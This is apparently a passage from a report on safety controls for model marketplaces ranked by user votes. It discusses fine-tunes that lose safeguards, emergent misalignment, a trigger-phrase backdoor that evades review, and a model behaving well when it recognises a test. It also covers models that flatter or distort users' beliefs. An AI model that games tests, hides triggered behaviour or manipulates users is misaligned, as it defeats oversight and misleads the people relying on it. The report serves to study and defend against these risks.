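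The threat got xAI to make changes that were missing from its first attempt. But Grok stayed in the store throughout, and because the warning was private, users didn't know that Apple considered the app in breach of its rules. In June 2026 Apple added a similar procedure to its guidelines. An app with content violations may now face removal if its developer has no plan to fix them (MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026)).

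The start-up Ex-Human says it got no such chance. It sued Apple for removing its apps Botify AI and Photify AI and allegedly withholding $500,000 in revenue. It says the removal notice cited "dishonest or fraudulent activity" without giving details. The company also alleges that Apple wanted to protect its own image generator from competition. AppleInsider finds this implausible and suspects that Apple acted because of an MIT Technology Review report that Botify hosted chatbots that claimed to be under 18 and offered sexual content. Some had appeared on Botify's front page with millions of likes, so users' votes had not filtered them out.

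The case was still pending in June 2026. Ex-Human may struggle to win, because in March a judge ruled in a different case that Apple's developer agreement lets it remove any app "with or without cause" (*Apple Wins Musi App Store Removal Lawsuit* (2026)). This broad power lets a store act quickly, but a developer who doesn't know which rule she broke can't fix the problem. Ex-Human's complaint would be harder to dismiss if Apple published its reasons and applied them to both large and small companies.

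### Custom chatbots in the GPT Store

The GPT Store, which OpenAI opened in January 2024, offers custom versions of ChatGPT called GPTs. A GPT consists of written instructions, sometimes with added files or connections to outside services. OpenAI's model writes the replies. The store soon had more than three million GPTs. OpenAI used both automated and human review.

*On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2024) examined 786,036 chatbots from six stores, 84% of them from the GPT Store. It searched for harmful content using a dictionary of 31,783 words, an automated detector and conversations with the chatbots. It concluded that 15,996, or about 2%, produced content such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm. Another 15,146 had misleading descriptions.

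The 2% covers all six stores, not the GPT Store alone. The researchers could obtain the instructions of only 3.5% of the GPTs, so they may have missed many violations. But they found Character.AI's chatbots by searching for harmful keywords, which would push the figure up. During the five-month study, 5,462 chatbots disappeared from the stores, but only 132 of them seemed to have broken a policy.

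*Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025), a smaller study, found a far higher rate by questioning each chatbot directly. Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues sent automated test prompts to 782 GPTs for romance, cybersecurity and academic work, then had a language model judge the replies against OpenAI's policies. They found signs of a violation in 58.7% of the GPTs. They had chosen categories where violations were likely, so the rate across the whole store was probably lower. Popular GPTs were no more likely than others to comply, which suggests that users weren't filtering out the violations that reviewers missed. Most violations came from the underlying model rather than from the GPT creators' additions.

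OpenAI banned GPTs devoted to romantic companionship, but a search for "girlfriend" returned several, according to *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024). Users couldn't see other violations. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) examined 4,592 connections between GPTs and outside services. Some collected passwords, which OpenAI prohibits, and only 5.8% clearly disclosed what they collected. Users who don't know that a chatbot has taken their passwords can't vote against it for that reason.

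### Fine-tunes on Civitai

Civitai is closer to a marketplace of submitted models, because its users upload actual fine-tunes. Other people can download and rate them, and post pictures made with them. Many are small files that change the weights of a base model such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, which can enable it to reproduce an art style or a particular person's face.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) analysed the public descriptions of models on Civitai and Hugging Face. It identified almost 35,000 deepfake models, which are fine-tunes that depict a real, identifiable person. Most were on Civitai, and 96% depicted women. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 downloads each. Making one could require as few as 20 photographs and as little as 15 minutes on a good home computer.

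Many of the deepfake models' descriptions signalled that the models were meant for sexual images. Both sites' terms prohibited sexual images of people who hadn't consented, and Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the sites enforced those terms poorly. The true number of such models is probably higher, since people can keep them on their own computers or share them privately. The download count doesn't show how many images people made, because one copy can produce any number of them.

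In spring 2025, pressure from the companies that handled its card payments led Civitai to restrict several kinds of sexual content and, in May, to ban models and images of real people altogether. The ban removed the most convenient source of deepfake models, which Civitai's written terms had failed to do, but the files still existed. In July, 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. If those were all among the models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted, about one in seven of the counted models was publicly available again within two months.

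### Why a fine-tune is harder to review than an app

Reviewers can inspect an app's code, see which data it asks for and try its menus. The phone's operating system blocks the app from using the camera or the user's location without permission. Nobody can yet tell from a fine-tuned model's weights how it will answer a lonely teenager, so reviewers have to talk to it and judge what it writes.

Reviewers may have to talk to a model for a long time before they see it fail. If a model encourages dangerous behaviour in 5% of its conversations with susceptible users, and 2% of users are susceptible, it fails in about one conversation in 1,000. A reviewer who tries 300 typical conversations has a 74% chance of seeing no failures, and would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. On a platform with a million conversations a day, the same model would fail about 1,000 times a day.

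Reviewers also can't assume that a fine-tune is as safe as the model it came from. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Even after training on Alpaca, a popular set of harmless instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 31.8% of the researchers' dangerous requests, up from 5.5%. For Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, the rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. A likely reason is that almost every example teaches the model to do as it is asked, which makes it less likely to refuse. Those models are old, but the finding explains why a developer who only wants livelier stories may submit an unsafe model without knowing it.

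Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. When asked about its wishes or philosophical views, for example, the model sometimes praised tyrants or said that AI should enslave humans. It gave answers like these about 20% of the time on a chosen set of questions. The effect did not appear in a version trained on the same code with examples in which users asked for insecure code for a class. *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

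The researchers also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain phrase. On other subjects, this model seemed normal unless the phrase was present. Like the hairstyle app that became a nudify tool for people who clicked on a particular advertisement, it would pass a review by anyone who didn't know the trigger.

### From app stores to model marketplaces

A marketplace that runs submitted models on its own computers has some advantages over an app store. The developer can't change a model after review if the platform freezes the weights, the prompts and any other parts she supplied. When the platform withdraws a model, every user loses access at once, whereas a nudify app removed from a store keeps working on the phones that already have it. Chaiverse received about 7,000 models in a year, fewer than Apple's reviewers handle in a morning, so a marketplace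 could spend far more time reviewing each one.

Other parts of app review work poorly for AI models. Apple can reject an app for copying another, but a model marketplace has little reason to ban imitation when every entry is a modified copy of a base model. The GPT Store's rules on instructions and outside services are of limited use because a fine-tune can have harmful behavior that doesn't appear in its instructions or the services it uses. A rejected fine-tune, like the ones Civitai banned, can be uploaded to any other site that accepts it.

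The app stores' experience suggests that operators shouldn't rely on developers' descriptions of what they submit, and that banning something achieves little if the ranking still promotes it. On a platform with a router, a harmful model can reach users without appearing in a search, because the router sends them to it.

Outside scrutiny exposed many of the nudify apps, but it would be much weaker on such a platform. Anyone with a phone can find an app by name, install it and test it, but a researcher using a chat app that hides its models' names can't choose which model answers, and may not be able to find out afterwards. If a platform served 100 models equally often, she would need about 30,000 conversations to have 300 with the one she suspected.

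## Safety controls for a marketplace driven by votes

A marketplace operator can apply controls to a submitted model when it enters the marketplace, when the platform scores it, when it first gets traffic, when users vote on it, while it remains popular and when it is removed. The table separates controls that companies already use from stronger ones that no model marketplace is known to use.

| Stage | In use | Proposed |
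|---|---|---|
| Entry | Chai says its staff try to provoke harmful replies from each model before release | Secret tests on the exact files that will serve users, repeated after every update |
| Scoring | Arena subtracts the effect of style | A ceiling on harmful replies, whatever the win rate |
| First traffic | Chai showed new submissions to volunteers first | A traffic cap that rises only as evidence of safety builds up |
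| Voting | Social media companies survey users about individual posts | Asking chatbot users to judge an answer again weeks later |
| Monitoring | Arena measures which styles win votes | Tracking honesty and safety across all models, weighted by traffic |
| Removal | App stores remove apps, close accounts and hear appeals | Holding back prize money until data on harm arrive |

### Entry tests

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards by different amounts even when the data and method stay the same. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two harmless datasets and then sent them 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning made the models comply more often in every case. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the random choices made during training.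 In the most extreme case, the model from one run complied with 73% of the requests and the model from another complied with 82%. A developer who repeats an approved training process may therefore get a less safe model.

Later work found a less consistent effect. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models on tasks such as school maths and science questions. By the end of training, only the smallest had become more harmful on average, and one had become safer. The results also depended on the judge. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions answered dangerous requests with a single letter, and the automated judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. An operator would need people to check a sample of the judge's decisions.

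Public fine-tunes vary just as much. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared eight models from the Llama-3.2-1B family with Meta's own chat version. The eight scored 4.9 points lower for safety on average, mostly because of two models. The other six averaged about 1.3 points lower, and one of them scored 6.2 points higher than Meta's version. Four models from a Qwen family showed no loss in safety on average. The paper also measured how often each model refused harmless requests. Entry tests should measure this too, or a model could pass by refusing everything.

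The operator should run the tests itself and keep the questions secret, so that developers can't train on them. Even then, a harmful model can pass by luck if its developer submits enough versions. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply in 1% of test conversations, and the test requires 300 conversations without one. The model has a 4.9% chance of passing once, but a developer who submits 20 equally bad versions has a 63% chance that at least one passes. If every model that passes has to pass again with new questions, the chance that at least one passes both times is about 5%.

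Entry tests also create selection pressure, because only models that pass can compete for votes. This pressure is useful if the tests resemble real use. But a model could learn to recognise a test and behave well for it, much as the late version of o3 kept its promises when it believed its grader rewarded honesty. Operators can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations that users have agreed to share. They can also compare each model's test results with its behaviour in live conversations. If a model breaks the rules in 0.1% of test conversations but 1% of live ones, the operator should suspend it and find out why.

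### Checking that users get the tested model

A good test result is of little use if users then get a different model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared the outputs of 31 commercial services offering Llama models with those of the weights Meta released, and found that 11 were measurably different. Some of the differences may have come from compressing the model to save money.

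*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied resellers that offer unofficial access to well-known models. Of the 24 model services tested, 11 failed an identity check based on the model's answers. On a medical test, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of questions correctly through Google's official service, but about 37% through the resellers. The identity check gives a probability rather than proof, and a service that passes could still switch models later.

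Occasional model switching is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes how a dishonest provider could save money by sending only a small share of requests to a cheaper model. If it switched 2% of requests, an auditor who collected 100 replies would get only two from the cheaper model on average.

A marketplace that hosts submitted models can avoid most of this problem by serving only the versions it has tested. Before testing a model, it computes a hash of the model file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. It then serves the model only if the hash still matches. The check also has to cover the prompts, the settings and any reward model. After an update, the marketplace can keep serving the old version while it tests the new one.

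If developers host their own models, the operator needs stronger proof. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests inside secure hardware, which produces a signed record linking the results to a particular model. Like a hash, this record does not improve a weak safety test. In the prototype, running the model in secure hardware cost 2.2 times as much as running it on an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as on a graphics processor.

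### A ceiling on harmful replies

Once a model has passed, the operator has to decide how its safety record affects its rank. One option is to subtract a penalty:

score = win rate − 5 × violation rate

The violation rate is the share of conversations in which the model breaks the platform's safety rules. A model that wins 55% of votes and has a violation rate of 1% scores 0.55 − (5 × 0.01), or 0.500. A model that wins 50% of votes and has a violation rate of 0.1% scores 0.50 − (5 × 0.001), or 0.495. The first model ranks higher, although it would break the rules in 10,000 of every million conversations, compared with 1,000 for the second.

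A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem, because under any penalty a developer can make up for more violations by winning more votes. With a weight of 6, the safer model leads by 0.494 to 0.490. But the rival would retake the lead, with a score of 0.500, if it kept its 1% violation rate and won 56% of the votes.

If the operator sets a ceiling of 0.2% on violation rates and excludes every model above it, a model with a 1% rate can't get traffic however popular it is. Votes then rank only the remaining models.

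Evidence from clinicians' votes suggests that safety needs to be measured separately from preference. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 blind choices by more than 700 clinicians, who also rated the answers for harmlessness and accuracy. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, while Llama 3.3 70B, which came second to last in the votes, failed in 6.8%. The models didn't all answer the same questions, so this isn't a fair safety ranking. But if experts' votes don't reliably identify the safer answer, ordinary users' votes are unlikely to do better.

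The same study suggests setting ceilings by subject. Across all the models tested, clinicians found serious problems in 89.9% of answers about heart tracings and in almost none about general surgery. A model could stay below an overall ceiling and still be dangerous on one subject.

Enforcing a ceiling on violations requires a large test because measured rates are uncertain. Suppose the operator checks 10,000 conversations and allows at most 12 violations. A model with a true violation rate of 0.2% would pass about 4% of the time, which is strict enough. But a model with a true rate of 0.1% would fail about 21% of the time, so the operator would reject some good models.

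A ceiling also gives developers no reason to improve once they are safely below it, so the operator can still penalize qualifying models for the harmful responses they produce. It should also set separate ceilings for different harms, because a limit that is reasonable for crude jokes would be far too high for encouraging suicide.

### How much traffic a new model should get

Evidence that users like a model arrives much sooner than evidence that it is safe. For n votes, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is:

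√(0.25/n)

With 400 votes, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 2.5 percentage points. A win rate of 55% is two standard errors above 50%, which is roughly the usual standard for ruling out chance. A model that users really prefer 55% of the time would reach that standard in about half of such tests. The operator would need about 780 votes for an 80% chance of detecting the preference.

Rare harm takes far longer to rule out. If a model causes harm in a fraction p of its conversations, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the operator needs enough harm-free conversations to bring that chance down to 5%:

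0.9999ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000

Dividing three by a harm rate gives the approximate number of harm-free conversations needed to rule out that rate with 95% confidence. After 400 harm-free conversations, the votes may already show a clear preference, but the operator can rule out only harm rates above about 1 in 133.

The operator should therefore cap a new model's trial at 30,000 conversations, however well it does in the votes. If the harm rate is 1 in 10,000, the trial will include about three harmful conversations. On a platform with a million conversations a day, if a router sent all traffic to the same model after 400 votes, about 100 conversations a day would be harmful. Spreading the trial over 30 days, with a cap of 1,000 conversations a day (0.1% of traffic), allows time for some delayed harm to appear.

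After a harm-free trial, the operator can raise the cap in steps. The true rate of harmful conversations could still be close to 1 in 10,000, so the next 30,000 conversations might include about three. If the operator accepts that risk at every step, it can double the model's total number of conversations each time. If one harmful conversation occurs and isn't serious enough to end the trial, the operator needs about 47,000 conversations in total to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000.

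Trials take up a lot of traffic. If 100 models started trials every week, the trials would use three million conversations a week, or 43% of the traffic on a platform with a million conversations a day. A smaller platform would have to admit fewer models or accept weaker evidence.

The calculation also holds only if the operator notices every harmful conversation. If its software misses half of them, the operator needs twice as many conversations with no detected harm. If 2% of users are especially susceptible to manipulation, a trial of 30,000 conversations includes only about 600 with them, enough to rule out harm rates above 1 in 200 for that group. Volunteers may also differ from other users, so the operator should choose the trial's users at random from those who agree to take part.

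### Asking users again later

A month-long trial also gives the operator time to collect delayed votes, in which users judge an answer again after seeing its consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much difference this can make by training one shopping chatbot on simulated users' immediate reactions and another on their reactions after they had learned more about the outcome of their purchase.

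The researchers then tested both chatbots with 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to rely on the chatbot to learn which products met it. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then found out whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

| Training | First rating (out of 5) | Second rating (out of 5) | Regret rate |
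|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reactions | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Reactions after learning the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

An operator would see almost no difference between the two chatbots on the first rating, but the second clearly favours the one trained on later reactions. Shopping is an easy case, though, because buyers soon learn whether a television has the feature they wanted. People who ask whether to leave a partner may never find out whether the advice was good.

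Delayed votes also fail when users don't realise they were misled. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for the potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000. The study also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, and those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

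Ratings were below average for conversations with signs that users had acted against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. One user, for example, had sent a message written by the chatbot and later said "it wasn't me". However, ratings were above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. A delayed vote could reflect regret about a sent message, but someone who still believes a conspiracy theory will probably approve of the chatbot that confirmed it.

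Many users won't answer a delayed question. If 5% answer one sent a month later, a trial with 30,000 users would produce 1,500 delayed votes. People who were harmed or left the platform may be less likely to answer, so the results could make a model look better than it is. The operator can still use immediate votes to choose which models to test further, but should wait for delayed votes before raising a model's traffic cap.

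### Counting more than engagement

Social media companies have years of experience with signals other than engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven major platforms. Five of the seven were already surveying users about individual posts, for example by asking whether a post had been worth their time. Surveys are harder to manipulate than likes or reports because a platform can send them to a random sample of users.

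Survey answers are scarce, so platforms train models to predict them. One platform said the correlation between predicted and actual answers was typically only about 0.2. Participants also found that people rarely choose anything below four on a five-point scale. In 2018 YouTube tried a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", which leaves more room to distinguish good from excellent.

Another signal used on social media is approval from people who usually disagree. An internal Facebook study found that comments that attracted a politically diverse audience tended to be more helpful and respectful. This signal may work less well for chatbots, because a chatbot can win approval from both sides by telling each user what they want to hear, while everyone on a social network sees the same comment.

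In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared engagement with what people said they wanted. They asked 806 Twitter users about posts chosen by the company's engagement-based algorithm and about the most recent posts from accounts they followed. Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly more overall, but rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent ones. The algorithm also selected angrier posts.

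When the researchers ranked the same posts by users' stated preferences, the results were less angry and partisan, almost entirely because users saw fewer posts from political opponents and less hostility toward their own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Asking users what they want may therefore reduce outrage on a marketplace without reducing the advantage of models that agree with them.

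An operator may worry that ranking for quality will drive users to less careful rivals. Cunningham and colleagues describe two tests that suggest such losses can be temporary. When YouTube reduced recommendations of "trashy" videos, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks but had recovered and begun to rise after three months. When Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users, that group was more active than other users after a month but less active after two years.

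These tests involved content like clickbait, which people tend to resent. Users may be more attached to a flattering companion, and after Character.AI restricted teenagers, some moved to smaller sites. Operators can measure the loss by withholding a new quality measure from a random group, as Facebook did, and following both groups for at least several months. They shouldn't do this with a ceiling on serious harm, because the group without it would be exposed to models already known to be dangerous.

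### Monitoring all the models together

Every model on a platform can stay below the ceiling while the average reply becomes more flattering. To notice this, an operator has to measure traits across the whole platform, weighting each model by its traffic.

Suppose model A has 60% of the traffic and flatters users in 10% of its replies, while model B has 40% and flatters them in 20%, so 14% of all replies are flattering. A week later, each model has half the traffic and an update has raised A's rate to 12%, so the overall rate is 16%. Without the update it would have been 15%, so the shift in traffic added one percentage point and the update added another. These are the selection and transmission terms of the Price equation. The operator can correct the effect of the traffic shift by changing the ranking rule, and the effect of the update by rejecting it.

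The operator also needs to know which traits win votes, including ones that nobody thought to measure. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding them. Software converts each of two competing answers into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network breaks the difference into a few recurring features. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how strongly the feature is associated with winning votes, controlling for answer length.

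In Arena votes on questions without objectively correct answers, using headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's win rate by 19 points, while refusing the user's request lowered it by 31. Some of those refusals were probably unnecessary, but Movva and colleagues found that voters often chose toxic content over a refusal. In another dataset, people preferred answers that declined violent or illegal requests, so the result depends on who votes. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which describes another tool for linking traits to votes, also found that arena votes did little to encourage less harmful answers.

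These findings suggest that, in any marketplace with similar voters, a model that refuses dangerous requests could lose enough votes for a router to favour its rivals, even though few prompts call for a refusal.

An operator can correct votes that reward harmful answers. When Movva and colleagues relabelled such votes in the Arena data, training on the corrected data improved results on a safety benchmark by 37%, with no loss of general performance. Elhassan and colleagues reversed a clinician's vote when that clinician had rated the losing answer safer or more accurate, and the resulting ranking gave more weight to safety.

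Monitoring also has limits, because a platform-wide average can hide harm to a small group, and measuring honesty or manipulation means analysing private conversations. Sharma and colleagues used software that summarised groups of similar conversations, so researchers didn't have to read users' chats without permission. An operator could do the same, but would still need a sample of conversations from consenting users to check the summaries.

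### Removal, appeals and prizes

When the operator finds a dangerous model, it should stop routing new conversations to it immediately and move existing ones to another model. It can investigate afterwards. If the model is part of a blend, the operator also has to check the other models in it, since they may have continued its harmful replies.

Users can help find dangerous models, but they don't know which model answered on a blind platform, so the report button should attach the model's identity and version to each report. Rivals may send false reports, so one report should trigger a check rather than a removal. Cunningham and colleagues describe platforms that limit the influence of any one user's reports or give more weight to people whose past reports were reliable. LinkedIn uses reports to decide which posts its human reviewers see first.

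Removing a model achieves little if the developer can upload it again under another name. Zhang and colleagues found that 15 of the 17 resellers they identified were run by individuals with no verifiable identity. A marketplace could check developers' identities privately and still let them publish under a pseudonym. A hash would catch an exact copy of a banned model. A statistical comparison of outputs, like the one Gao and colleagues used, could detect some altered copies, but further fine-tuning might disguise the model.

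Developers need a way to appeal because some removals will be wrong. In the earlier ceiling test, about one in five models with a true violation rate of 0.1% would fail. The operator can tell the developer which rule the model broke and show similar examples without revealing the secret questions. Someone who wasn't involved in the original decision should handle the appeal, using new test conversations.

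An operator can also discourage harmful models by delaying prizes and cancelling them if it finds serious harm. Suppose the top model wins $10,000, and an honest developer has a 10% chance of winning. If manipulating users raises that chance to 15%, manipulation is worth $1,500 on average and honesty $1,000 when the operator pays immediately. If the operator instead holds the money for 90 days and catches half of manipulative winners in that time, the average value of manipulation falls to $750. In this example, honesty pays better whenever the chance of being caught is more than one in three.

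The delay also hurts honest developers, some of whom may need the money sooner to pay for computing. The platform could pay part of the prize at once, though a dishonest developer would keep that part too. Because developers also compete for recognition, the winner's title should remain provisional until the platform has the harm data.

### Users' choices and small developers

Some users will object that adults should decide for themselves what kind of chatbot they want. This objection is strong against rules about tone, swearing or fictional romance. It is weaker against rules that stop a model from inventing medical facts, because the user hasn't agreed to be misled, or from helping someone hurt another person. Sharma and colleagues also warn that an AI can disempower users by replacing their values with its own, even if the aim is to help them. They acknowledge that people may give high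 ratings to a chatbot that makes decisions for them because they want to defer to it.

Settings can allow for different tastes, but few people change them. According to an internal Meta document cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the option on, but 35% left it on when it was the default. A marketplace could start everyone with a candid model and let adults choose a more flattering one, though most would probably keep the default. The ceilings on serious harm would apply to both models.

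The controls could also make it harder for small developers to compete. A large company can afford lawyers, secure hardware and months without prize money, while a hobbyist may give up. The operator can reduce the burden by running the entry tests at its own expense, and should avoid requiring large deposits.

Trial places also need fair rules. If a platform with seven million conversations a week sets aside 10% of them for trials of 30,000 conversations each, it has room for only 23 new models a week. One company could fill every place with variants of the same model. Meta tested 27 such variants on Arena. Limiting each developer to one trial at a time would leave room for newcomers and make it harder for large companies to win by submitting many versions.
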